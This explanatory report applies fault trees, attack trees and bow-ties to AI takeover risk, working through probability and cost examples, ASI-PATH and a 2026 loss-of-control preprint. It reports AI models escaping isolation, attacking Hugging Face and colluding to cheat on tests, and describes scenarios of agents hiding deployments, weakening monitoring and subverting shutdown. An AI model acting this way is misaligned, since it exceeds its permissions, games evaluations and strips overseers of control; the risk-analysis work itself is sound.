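# Attack trees, kill chains and fault trees applied to AI takeover analysis

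## Breaking an AI takeover into steps

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control over human affairs that people did not grant and cannot take back. It has never happened, so nobody can estimate its likelihood by counting past cases. Engineers, security analysts and military planners face a similar problem with rare disasters and new kinds of attack. They break a bad outcome into smaller events or actions and examine each one separately. Researchers who study AI takeover have borrowed this method, which is usually called decomposition.

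Work on AI repeatedly uses three tools for breaking a takeover into steps. The fault tree, a diagram that works back from an unwanted outcome to the combinations of failures that could cause it, comes from reliability engineering. PTC's *FTA Overview*, a software vendor's manual, traces it to 1962 work by Bell Telephone Laboratories for the Minuteman missile. The attack tree, which has an attacker's goal at its root and alternative ways to reach it as branches, comes from computer security. The kill chain, an ordered list of stages that an attacker must complete, comes from military targeting, where the stages run from finding a target to striking it.

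### Misalignment, loss of control and takeover

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. "Aims" here means what the system's actions tend to bring about, and does not imply consciousness. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes this sense of "misaligned" from looser ones. Some researchers call a system misaligned whenever it does a task badly, such as when a chatbot invents a citation. Others mean that its use worsens some social trend, such as polarisation. Research on takeover is about systems that steer the world towards effects people do not want, which takes competence. Making a chatbot more accurate stops it inventing citations, but the same improvement may make a system with bad aims more dangerous.

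Such aims can arise without anyone wanting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published in February 2026, describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had kept its skill but learned the wrong goal. In other cases, the developer specifies the goal badly. For instance, feedback meant to reward correct answers has made systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making those answers more accurate.

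Loss of control is the state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and takeover is its most severe form. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) points out that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that people may also keep control of an unaligned one if their safeguards are good enough.

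Definitions of loss of control differ on whether it includes cases where people can regain control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed definition in the literature and proposed degrees of loss, graded by how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. The disagreement mattered in practice in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that observers called this the first real-world loss-of-control scenario, though the immediate consequences were limited. The incident would not count under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

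In a takeover, people lose control and the AI gains it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can also lose control through disruption alone, with no AI gaining any. If an AI system wrecked a country's payment network, neither people nor the system would control the network. People might also gradually hand over decisions until they could no longer oversee them, without any AI resisting. Or a small group might use obedient and very capable AI to dominate everyone else, in which case people would still hold the power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) weighs that danger against misalignment. Analysts most often decompose scenarios closer to the one in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), where misaligned systems disempower the people trying to control them.

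### Why analysts take the scenario apart

The claim that a misaligned AI might take over is very hard to test as a whole. Breaking it into steps produces narrower claims that analysts can check against evidence, starting with what the system would have to be able to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven relevant capabilities, including deception, evading oversight, persuading people and making working copies of itself. It adds that the system must also tend to use these capabilities harmfully, and that people must have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do so.

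*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sketches a takeover in three broad steps: planning and acquiring resources, gaining influence in society, and finally disempowering people. It accepts that nobody can foresee how a system more capable than any person would act, and compares such a system to a chess program that is certain to win even though its moves can't be predicted. The steps describe what a takeover would need, so they don't depend on predicting the system's specific actions. It is debatable how much this distinction helps, because a sufficiently inventive system might not need everything on an analyst's list.

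Researchers can then grade the evidence for each item on the list. Uuk and colleagues did this for eight properties, using 19 empirical studies. They rated the evidence for strategic deception "weakly plausible" and the evidence for autonomous replication only "speculative", because the two studies of replication pointed in opposite directions. These labels describe the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities. The systems covered date from mid-2025 or earlier.

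New evidence can then change one item without changing the others. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI agents could not sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require. The attack on Hugging Face came five months later. Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, described in *the hugging face attack surprised me* how some 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another formed teams and worked together for days on elaborate ways to cheat. An analyst who had marked long autonomous operation as out of reach would have to revise that item but could leave the one for persuasion unchanged.

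A second reason to break a takeover into steps is to find where people could intervene. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, divides the response into detection, escalation and containment. It identifies weaknesses in each, including the lack of a clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Comparing a division like this with a list of takeover steps shows which safeguards could interrupt each step and which steps have none.

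The last reason to break a takeover into steps is to estimate how likely it is. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as building scenarios that run from a source of danger to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each one is. They argue that neither activity is much use alone, because scenarios are needed to show the causes of harm and estimates are needed to choose between precautions. Like most people in this field, they take nuclear power as their precedent. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale attempt to estimate the probability of a catastrophe by splitting it into smaller events, giving each a probability and combining the results. They also warn that the method assumes analysts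 can identify most ways of failing in advance, which is reasonable for a reactor with well-understood parts but doubtful for AI systems that operate in open-ended settings.

### Working backward and working forward

An analyst can start a decomposition from either end. To work backward, the analyst fixes the outcome, called the top event, and asks what combinations of causes could produce it, then asks the same about each cause until the remaining ones, called leaves, are simple enough to judge directly. Fault trees and attack trees are both built this way.

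Working forward means picking a first event and asking what could happen next. The standard tool for this is the event tree. In a nuclear plant, the first event might be a loss of coolant. The analyst takes each safety system in turn and draws one branch where it works and another where it fails. Each path through the tree is then one way the event could lead to an accident or end safely.

Cotra's essay describes a takeover scenario in chronological order. First, AI agents set up a hidden deployment of themselves inside an AI company. Cotra thought frontier systems would probably be capable of this within six months of August 2026. The agents then recruit newer and more capable models and weaken the monitoring that might expose them. Meanwhile, the company hands more and more of its work to these same systems, until they control the development of their own successors. By then, governments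 and armed forces may depend completely on the systems, which could then gain hard power.

Telling the scenario forward shows the order and pace of events, so a reader can ask at each point why nobody intervened. But it covers only one route, and refuting it shows little about the others. Someone working backward from the same ending would soon find other routes, including some that never involve an AI company. A tree built backward shows these alternatives together but usually omits the timing. Many analysts therefore work backward to find routes and forward to check whether a given route could happen.

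### Gates and the product rule

A list of steps does not show how the steps combine. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study, which grades each property separately and does not model their joint effect. Trees show how steps combine by using gates, which link an event to the items below it. An event above an AND gate occurs only if all the items below it occur, as when a safe opens only if two people turn their keys. An event above an OR gate occurs if one or more of the items below it occur, as the textbook chapter *Fault Tree Analysis* explains. For example, a car will not move if it has no fuel or a dead battery.

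The gates also fix how probabilities combine. For an AND gate, the probability that several steps all happen is the product of each step's probability given the earlier ones:

P(S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁ and … and Sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". For example, the chance that the top card of a shuffled pack is an ace is 4 in 52. If it is, three aces remain among 51 cards, so the chance that the top two cards are both aces is 4/52 × 3/51, or 1 in 221. Ignoring the first card and multiplying 4/52 by itself would wrongly give 1 in 169. Drawing one ace makes a second less likely, but in a takeover scenario an early success may well make the next one more likely, since a system that has beaten one safeguard is probably more capable than one that has not. Ignoring this dependence can produce a far larger error than in the card example.

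For an OR gate with two inputs, the probability is the sum of the two, less the probability that both happen:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction prevents double counting. Adding a condition under an AND gate can never raise the result, and adding a route under an OR gate can never lower it. Two analysts with the same beliefs can therefore reach different totals because one thought of more conditions and the other thought of more routes.

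### A small example

A tree with four leaves can show how all this fits together. Its top event is that an AI holds computing resources that people cannot take back. This falls well short of a takeover, because an AI could hold those resources without governing anyone, but it would plausibly need something like this first.

```
An AI holds computing resources that people cannot take back
└─ AND
   ├─ M   The system persistently pursues a goal its developers reject
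   ├─ OR
   │  ├─ A   It gains control of computing outside the developer
   │  └─ B   It gains control of computing inside the developer
   └─ C   People fail to reverse this in time
```

In a single line, the top event requires M and (A or B) and C. The brackets matter, because C applies to both routes: people might win back computing at another company just as they might at the developer. By the product rule, the probability of the top event is

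P(M) × P(A or B | M) × P(C | M and (A or B))

The July 2026 incident roughly illustrates the leaves in practice. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, so both A and B came true to a limited degree, which an OR gate allows. C did not, since OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, after which staff stopped the test runs and quarantined the model mainly responsible. Whether M came true is less clear. The agents worked for days to cheat on their test, which OpenAI plainly rejects, but Cotra judges that they made little effort to hide from human investigators or to pursue a long-term strategy.

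Leaf B can occur without a break-in from outside. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes developers giving AI agents permissions much like those of employees. It reports that roughly 30,000 agents were working inside Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. A misaligned agent with such permissions would start with much of the access it needed.

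Leaf C depends on people and organisations as much as on technology. One team at OpenAI had noticed agents gaining unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what it meant. At Anthropic, according to Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and people review about 50 of them. Somani and colleagues caution that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects the danger, so the deadline set by "in time" in C comes sooner if A or B proceeds faster.

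One incident with limited damage is not enough to estimate a probability for any of these leaves. All figures given later for M, A, B and C only illustrate the arithmetic and are not real-world estimates.

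## Fault trees and the causes of a catastrophe

The four-leaf tree about computing resources is a small fault tree. Its gates show which combinations of leaves would produce the top event, but not which leaf matters most or how likely the top event is. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) explains how engineers work out both. It began as the text of a training course at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes it as the leading technical source on the method. NASA had long avoided calculating such probabilities because an early calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success. It resumed only after the Challenger accident in 1986.

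### Drawing the tree

The analyst starts by choosing the top event. Vesely and colleagues warn that a very general one makes the analysis unmanageable, while a very specific one gives too narrow a view of the system. For the Minuteman missile, engineers drew three trees, one of them for accidental ignition of the motor, and found that these led them to examine the whole system. All three top events were failures, because people agree about failure more easily than about success. For example, buyers may disagree about whether an aircraft that flies slower than planned is a success, but they all agree that a crash is a failure.

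AI takeover is harder to model because researchers disagree about what counts as losing control, and the wording of the top event determines which leaves the tree needs. If the analyst cut the words "that people cannot take back" from the example, the tree would no longer need leaf C (people fail to reverse the seizure in time), and the top event would become more likely.

The analyst then works backward from the top event, choosing the right gate at each step. Items under an AND gate jointly cause the event above them. An item under an OR gate is a more specific description of the event above it. For example, "the valve is closed because of a hardware fault" and "the valve is closed because of human error" are both ways for the valve to be closed. Similarly, leaves A and B are both ways for the AI to gain control of computing, either outside the developer or inside it. According to Vesely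 and colleagues, if an item under an OR gate is a cause that leads to something else, the analyst has probably left out an AND gate.

Some trees also need a gate that requires events to happen in a set order. Vesely and colleagues found that engineers rarely need it in practice, but analysts may need it more often for takeover scenarios. For instance, leaf C makes sense only after A or B has happened.

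Some branches have to stop early because there is too little information to continue. Vesely and colleagues mark these unfinished leaves with a diamond. In a fault tree for a nuclear plant, many leaves are parts with recorded failure rates. The handbook reprints a table of these rates from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, in which a pump fails to start about once in a thousand attempts. No such table exists for AI systems that pursue goals their developers reject, so an accurate drawing of the example would put M in a diamond, and probably the other three leaves too.

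### Minimal cut sets

A minimal cut set is a combination of leaves that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any leaf were removed. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a reactor that receives water through two pumps and then a single valve. The water stops if the valve fails closed or if both pumps fail, so the minimal cut sets are {valve} and {pump 1, pump 2}. The combination {valve, pump 1} would also stop the water, but it isn't minimal because the valve is enough by itself.

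To find the cut sets of a larger tree, the analyst writes each gate as an equation, substitutes the lower equations into the higher ones, multiplies out the brackets and deletes any combination that contains a smaller one. The example takes one line:

M and (A or B) and C = (M and A and C) or (M and B and C)

Its minimal cut sets are therefore {M, A, C} and {M, B, C}. Each has three members, so no single failure can cause the top event. Engineers often check for single-member sets, and they usually list the smallest sets first. If parts fail independently, each with probability 1 in 1,000, the probability that every part in a set fails is 1 in 1,000 for a set of one, 1 in a million for a set of two and 1 in a billion for a set of three.

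The same algebra shows that the top event cannot happen if M does not happen, if C does not happen, or if neither A nor B happens. A developer that made its own computing perfectly secure would rule out B, but the top event could still happen through A.

### From leaves to a probability

Suppose that M has probability 0.1, A 0.02, B 0.05 and C 0.5, and that the leaves are independent. The probability of each cut set is the product of its members:

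P(M, A, C) = 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.001

P(M, B, C) = 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025

Adding the two gives 0.0035, which counts twice the cases in which the AI gains computing both inside and outside the developer. Removing the double count gives the exact figure:

P(top event) = 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.05 − 0.02 × 0.05) × 0.5 = 0.00345

Engineers call the simple sum the rare-event approximation. According to Vesely and colleagues, it is generally within 10 per cent of the true value when the result is below 0.1, and any error overstates the probability. It doesn't work for likely events. For example, two routes with a probability of 0.6 each would add up to 1.2, which is impossible.

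Importance measures show how much of the total runs through each part of the tree. The importance of a cut set is its probability divided by that of the top event. For a leaf, the analyst adds up all the cut sets that contain it and divides in the same way. Using the rare-event sum, the example gives:

| Leaf | Probability | Cut sets that contain it | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| M: the system pursues a goal its developers reject | 0.1 | both | 100% |
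| A: it gains computing outside the developer | 0.02 | {M, A, C} | 29% |
| B: it gains computing inside the developer | 0.05 | {M, B, C} | 71% |
| C: people fail to reverse this in time | 0.5 | both | 100% |

The set with B contributes the most. Halving B would cut the total by about 36 per cent and halving A by about 14 per cent, while halving either M or C would halve it. The measure leaves out cost, so securing a data centre might still be a better use of money if training a system not to form bad goals proved far harder. The result also depends on how the top event is worded. If the wording didn't require leaf C, the probability would double to 0.0069.

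Vesely and colleagues do not expect exact answers even for reactors. They write that "extreme precision is not required (and is not believed!)", since the aim is to get the order of magnitude right. They worry more about assuming that leaves are independent, because if leaves share a common cause, the true probability may be far higher than the calculated one. In that case, they recommend using the result only to compare designs. In the AI example, even the order of magnitude of M is disputed. The importance of A and B depends on the numbers, though the cut sets do not.

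### Event trees and bow-ties

A fault tree leads to one outcome, while an event tree can end in several. An event tree has a fork for each safeguard instead of a fault tree's AND and OR gates.

To continue the example, suppose an AI now holds computing that people cannot take back. Network operators try to cut the machines off from the internet, and fail with probability 0.4. If they fail, there is a 0.5 chance that essential services such as electricity and payments cannot keep running without those machines. The event tree has three endings: the operators isolate the machines (0.6), the machines stay connected but services survive (0.2), or services collapse (0.2). Multiplying the 0.2 for collapse by the fault tree's 0.00345 gives a probability of 0.00069 for the whole path from first causes to collapse.

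Joining the diagrams in this way produces a bow-tie, with the fault tree to the left of a central event and the event tree to the right. Safeguards on the left prevent the event and those on the right limit the damage. Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie for AI in which the central event is people losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. They put causes such as deceptive behaviour on the left, along with safeguards such as limits on computing. The right side has consequences such as the AI acquiring new resources, and safeguards such as a coordinated international shutdown. Some safeguards, such as an off switch, could belong on both sides. But an off switch that failed to prevent the loss of control would offer little protection afterwards, so an analyst who counts it as two independent safeguards will underestimate the harm.

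### ASI-PATH

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017; preprint 2016) presents a detailed fault tree for a scenario close to AI takeover. Barrett and Baum called the model ASI-PATH, after artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as AI significantly more intelligent than people in all respects.

In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. It produces ever more intelligent successors, a process known as takeoff, until at least one is superintelligent. The ASI gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, and uses it to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. The top of the tree contains six conditions:

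```
An ASI causes a global catastrophe
└─ AND
   ├─ An ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ 1  Superintelligence from AI takeoff is possible
   │     ├─ 2  People create a seed AI
   │     └─ 3  Containment fails
   └─ The ASI acts unsafely
      └─ AND
         ├─ 4  Human attempts to make its goals safe fail
         ├─ 5  The AI does not make its own goals safe
         └─ 6  Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely
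```

Every gate here is an AND gate, so blocking any one of the six conditions would prevent the catastrophe, but people have little influence over some of them. Nobody can choose whether superintelligence is possible, and Barrett and Baum cite Bostrom's argument that nothing could deter an AI with such a lead.

The top event is also narrower than a takeover. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, so their top event would not occur if a superintelligence took over the world and ran it kindly. The left-hand branch alone is closer to what most people mean by AI takeover.

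Below condition 2, the tree lists kinds of seed AI. One is a software copy of a human brain, which would require successfully scanning a brain, then translating the scan into digital form, then running the result. The others are new designs, including an AI with roughly human-level general intelligence and a "self-improvement specialist" that is worse than people at most things but unusually good at coding and AI research.

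Most of these lists end in a catch-all such as "other seed AI" or "other novel design". A catch-all keeps the tree logically complete, because any route the analyst missed falls under it. But the analyst has nothing to examine when judging how likely the catch-all is. If someone put a probability on "other seed AI", the figure would measure their confidence that the rest of the list is complete.

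Barrett and Baum add five possible interventions: boards to review risky research, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and enforcement, in which some AIs stop others from gaining a decisive advantage. They draw these as decision nodes, borrowed from influence diagrams, with arrows to the events each might change. Every leaf gets its own arrow because an intervention may work better on one leaf than on another. For example, a review board might find it easier to oversee AI modelled partly on the brain, which could require a large dedicated project, than AI that emerged from existing networks such as the internet.

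They assign no probabilities, explaining that many of the values are highly uncertain and that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. They offer the tree as a way to communicate about the risk and to see where action might help. Leaving out probabilities seems wise, since even the gates in the lower branches are in doubt.

### Where one gate changes the answer

In ASI-PATH, containment covers anything that stops an ASI from gaining a decisive advantage. Barrett and Baum divide it into limits on takeoff, which keep an AI from becoming superintelligent, and measures that hold back an AI that already is. They write that containment fails if either of these fails. But their next sentence, meant as a paraphrase, combines both failures, saying that an ASI gains a decisive advantage if a seed AI takes off and the resulting ASI is not contained.

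These two sentences describe different trees. Suppose each measure fails with probability 0.3, independently of the other. Containment then fails with probability 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.51 under an OR gate, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 under an AND gate. Changing one word makes failure more than five times as likely, even though each measure's failure probability stays the same. It also changes the advice, because each measure is a single point of failure under the OR gate, so both have to work, whereas each backs up the other under the AND gate.

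The paraphrase fits their definition better. If takeoff limits hold, there is no superintelligence to contain, and if they fail, the remaining measures could still stop a superintelligence from gaining a decisive advantage. Both the limits and the remaining measures must fail for it to gain that advantage, so they belong under an AND gate.

Barrett and Baum say they are unsure which gate to use for condition 4, which covers human attempts to make the AI's goals safe. They draw this branch in two ways. One version divides the attempts into three approaches: proving mathematically before launch that the goals will stay safe, steering the goals by reward and punishment during takeoff, and anything else. Each approach can fail in five ways (nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is wrong, an adversary interferes, or something else happens), and each failure can come before or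 during takeoff, which gives 30 leaves.

The other version lists specific measures and joins them with gates marked "AND/OR?". Four of the measures belong in the seed AI before launch: goals that will be safe after takeoff, goals that stay stable as the AI improves itself, openness to later training, and a catch-all. The gate is AND if any one of these would be enough, because all four must then fail for this part of the plan to fail. For example, an AI that accepts correction might not need safe goals at the start, because people could fix them later. If all four are necessary, a single failure is enough and the gate is OR. This could be the case because safe goals are of little use if they change during takeoff.

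If each of the four measures failed independently with probability 0.3, the AND gate would give 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent. The OR gate would give 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each possible gate. If the two gates are equally likely, the result is about 38 per cent, but that average matches neither theory of how safety works. Finding out which gate is right would help much more than better estimates of the four failure rates.

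### What has dated in the seed AI picture

Barrett and Baum cite IBM Watson's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as a recent sign of progress, and parts of their scenario are similarly dated. They picture a project that builds a seed AI, launches it and then watches it take off. Today's developers instead release a succession of systems and run many copies at once. If companies hand over their research to AI gradually, as in Cotra's scenario, there may be no single launch that serves as a deadline for all the safety work.

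Some entries on the list of seed AIs are more dated than others. Whole brain emulation, one of the two major types listed, has played no part in building the leading systems. The self-improvement specialist is much closer to current systems, since AI agents now do a good deal of programming.

Proving an AI's goals safe before launch poses a different problem. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers "grow" current systems by fitting enormous numbers of variables to data, so they have no complete blueprint of how the finished system works. A proof about the system's goals would need one. Touzet and colleagues want more research into verifiable AI, but for present systems the proof branch of ASI-PATH would mostly end at "no attempt".

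The ASI-PATH tree also omits a route that Barrett and Baum included in a companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (2017). In that chapter's simpler fault tree, people can also build a superintelligence directly, without a seed AI. A developer that relied on ASI-PATH alone might watch for self-improvement and miss this route.

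The chapter also covers timing, which the larger tree mostly leaves out. Barrett and Baum compare the risk to a race, since safety measures have to be ready before the superintelligence is. A fault tree can include "safety measures fail" as a leaf, but it doesn't show whether they arrived late. They propose adding an event tree with a branch for every year from 2015 to 2100, each with a probability that the decisive breakthrough comes in that year. An analyst could compare those probabilities with similar estimates of when safety measures will be ready.

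The upper part of ASI-PATH is still useful despite its age. An analyst could replace "people create a seed AI" with "AI systems take over most AI research" and keep the questions about containment and goals.

### Putting numbers on a disagreement

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) did put probabilities into the tree, in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They wanted to find out how much a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel matters. Goertzel had criticised Bostrom's arguments in print, and Baum and colleagues matched three of his disagreements with Bostrom to conditions in the tree.

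Baum and colleagues link containment to whether people would notice an AI's bad values in time. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. Goertzel thinks that lies are hard to keep up, so an AI with bad values would reveal them before it learned to deceive. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble".

Bostrom and Goertzel's dispute over human attempts to make an AI's goals safe was about how hard it is to teach an AI human values. Bostrom considers it very hard, while Goertzel considers it harder than teaching most other concepts, but not extraordinarily so. Their last disagreement was about whether an AI might improve its own goals. Bostrom expects it to protect its existing goals, since changing them would make them less likely to be achieved. Goertzel suggests that very intelligent minds may converge on shared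 values, though he grants that people might find some versions of those values abhorrent.

Baum and colleagues chose a probability to represent each position. They also chose weights for how convincing they found each one:

| Condition | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4: people fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
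| 5: the AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

They set the other three conditions to 1 for convenience. Multiplying down each column gives a catastrophe probability of about 0.51 on Bostrom's view and 0.1 on Goertzel's. The weighted version comes to about 0.25.

Baum and colleagues, not the two experts, supplied these figures. They say that they made the estimates with little effort, for illustration, and that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They also doubt that a seed AI is certain to be created, and a lower probability of that would lower all three results. They accept that both experts could be mistaken.

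The calculation is more useful for showing where Bostrom and Goertzel disagree. Bostrom's figure is about 5.1 times Goertzel's. The difficulty of giving an AI safe goals accounts for a factor of 2.25, whether an AI would improve its own goals for 1.9, and containment for only 1.2. Baum and colleagues favoured the sordid stumble partly because the AI of 2017 was nowhere near able to outwit people with lies. That reason has weakened, but swapping the two weights for containment would raise their estimate only from 25 to 29 per cent. The effect is small because they set the two containment values just 0.1 apart.

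The weighted average is harder to defend. The companion chapter warns that when experts start from different fundamental assumptions, averaging their views hides the difference that matters. Bostrom and Goertzel seem to be such a case. If one of them is right about how AI systems form values, the risk on these figures is near 0.5 or near 0.1, not the average of 0.25.

Baum and colleagues also used the tree to examine how strictly to confine an AI. Strict confinement makes containment less likely to fail, but it could also cut the AI off from the people and data it needs to learn human values, which would make condition 4 more likely. If confinement halved the chance of failure at condition 3 but doubled it at condition 4, the product of the two probabilities would not change. Bostrom has proposed isolating the scientists on an AI project from the outside world, while Goertzel argues that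 an open project would be safer. Baum and colleagues leave the choice open because nobody has measured either effect.

### A bow-tie for loss of control by 2070

A preprint posted in June 2026 goes much further with numbers. It presents a bow-tie with "loss of human control over advanced AI with autonomous strategic agency" at the centre, and estimates the chance of that event by 2070. On the left are six threats, each with a starting probability and two or three barriers, and each barrier has a probability of failing. Multiplying a threat's starting probability by the failure rates of its barriers gives its contribution to the total. With the study's most likely values, the left side works out as follows:

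| Threat | Starting probability | Chance that all its barriers fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking and gathering resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Irreversible lock-in of bad values | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Subverted shutdown mechanisms | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Weaponisation of aligned AI | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

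Before rounding, the contributions add up to 12.4 per cent. The study then uses Monte Carlo simulation to allow for uncertainty. Each input has a low, a most likely and a high value. The simulation picks a random value within each input's range, recalculates the total and repeats this 1,000 times. The median result was 12.8 per cent, and nine-tenths of the results fell between 11.3 and 14.4 per cent.

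This output adds very little to the guesses that went in. The simulation's central figure differs by less than half a percentage point from what a pocket calculator would give. The range is narrow because the simulation draws 23 inputs independently, so high values for some usually cancel low values for others. But if the experts were too optimistic about one barrier, they were probably too optimistic about others. Setting every input to its low value gives about 4 per cent, and setting them all high gives about 30 per cent. The study's own sensitivity test also suggests that the result is more uncertain than the narrow range implies, since changing only the starting probabilities moved it between 8.2 and 17.9 per cent.

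Some barriers also appear more than once. "Scalable alignment techniques" guard against three of the threats, and the simulation draws a separate value for each, as if people's errors about the technique were independent from one threat to the next.

Many of the inputs have weak support. The study's notes repeatedly say that a value is inferred from a source's general argument, with no direct quotation to back it. The notes justify a 45 per cent failure rate for alignment techniques partly by citing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI. But Ord's figure is the probability of the final outcome, which already accounts for every safeguard. The study also counts its agreement with expert estimates in its favour, although it built its inputs from estimates of the same kind.

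The choice of threats matters as much as the numbers. Weaponisation of aligned AI supplies a fifth of the total, although an aligned AI used as a weapon is still under its user's control. Without this threat, the total falls to about 10 per cent. Deceptive alignment and subverted shutdown appear as separate routes, each enough to cause loss of control, whereas ASI-PATH requires unsafe goals and failed containment to occur together. The ASI-PATH structure is more convincing, because a faulty shutdown mechanism does no harm unless someone needs to shut the AI down.

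On the right of the bow-tie, the study reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if people do lose control, and concludes that later safeguards would limit the damage in most cases. That reading is mistaken because the study's formula multiplies the severity of each consequence by the 12.8 per cent chance of losing control. The low score therefore mostly reflects the chance that people never lose control. With the study's most likely values, the formula gives about 1.8 with that factor and about 14 without it, which is above the top of the scale.

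The published inputs let readers test their own assumptions. Someone who thinks alignment techniques would fail 90 per cent of the time, rather than 45, can double the contributions of the three threats those techniques guard against. The total then rises from 12.4 to about 18 per cent.

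## Attack trees and the cheapest route to a goal

A misaligned AI could compare two routes to the same goal and take the easier one, whereas a pump in a fault tree doesn't choose whether to fail. Computer security analysts study opponents who make such choices, and they use attack trees to find the route an opponent would prefer.

Attack trees grew out of fault trees. *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) traces them to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss introduced in 1991. The security specialist Bruce Schneier named them attack trees in a 1999 magazine article.

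### Opening a safe

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) starts with the example of a safe. The attacker's goal is to open it, and an OR gate joins four ways to do so: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it will be easy to open later. AND gates appear further down the tree. To overhear the combination, for instance, the attacker must get the owner to say it aloud and be listening when that happens.

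The analyst gives each leaf a value and passes the values up to the root. If the values are costs, an AND gate adds those below it, because the attacker has to pay for every step. An OR gate takes the lowest, because the attacker needs only one of the options. In Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Paying that person a better salary might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cheapest attack would then be hiring thugs to make threats, for $60,000.

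Schneier also drew a tree for reading email encrypted with the program PGP. Users worried whether their encryption keys were long enough. The tree contained many attacks easier than breaking the encryption, such as compromising a computer used to read the message, so longer keys would have added almost no security.

### The example with costs

The four-leaf example needs a few changes before it can serve as an attack tree. Its top event becomes the attacker's goal. Leaf C, people's failure to reverse the seizure in time, becomes something the attacker does, namely outlasting their response. M, the system's pursuit of a goal its developers reject, leaves the tree and becomes an assumption about the attacker. In arbitrary cost units, the result is:

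```
Hold computing resources that people cannot take back          75
└─ AND (add)
   ├─ OR (take the cheaper)                                    55
   │  ├─ A   Gain control of computing outside the developer   70
   │  └─ B   Gain control of computing inside the developer    55
   └─ C   Outlast people's response                            20
```

The cheapest attack goes through the developer's own computing and costs 55 + 20 = 75. Going through A would cost 90.

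Suppose the developer makes route B harder and adds 30 units to its cost. An attack through B now costs 105, but the minimum rises only to 90, because the attacker can switch to A. The first 15 of the 30 units had all the effect. The same 30 units would have done more, or nothing, elsewhere in the tree:

| Change | Attack through A | Attack through B | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 75 | 75 |
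| Add 30 to A | 120 | 75 | 75 |
| Add 30 to B | 90 | 105 | 90 |
| Add 30 to C | 120 | 105 | 105 |

Both routes need C, so the attacker cannot avoid an increase in its cost. Making A harder does not raise the attacker's minimum cost until B costs more than A, whereas in the fault tree, making A less likely lowered the total probability even though B was the likelier route. The table omits the defender's costs, and adding 30 units to C might be far more expensive than adding 30 to B.

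### When costs can pass up a tree

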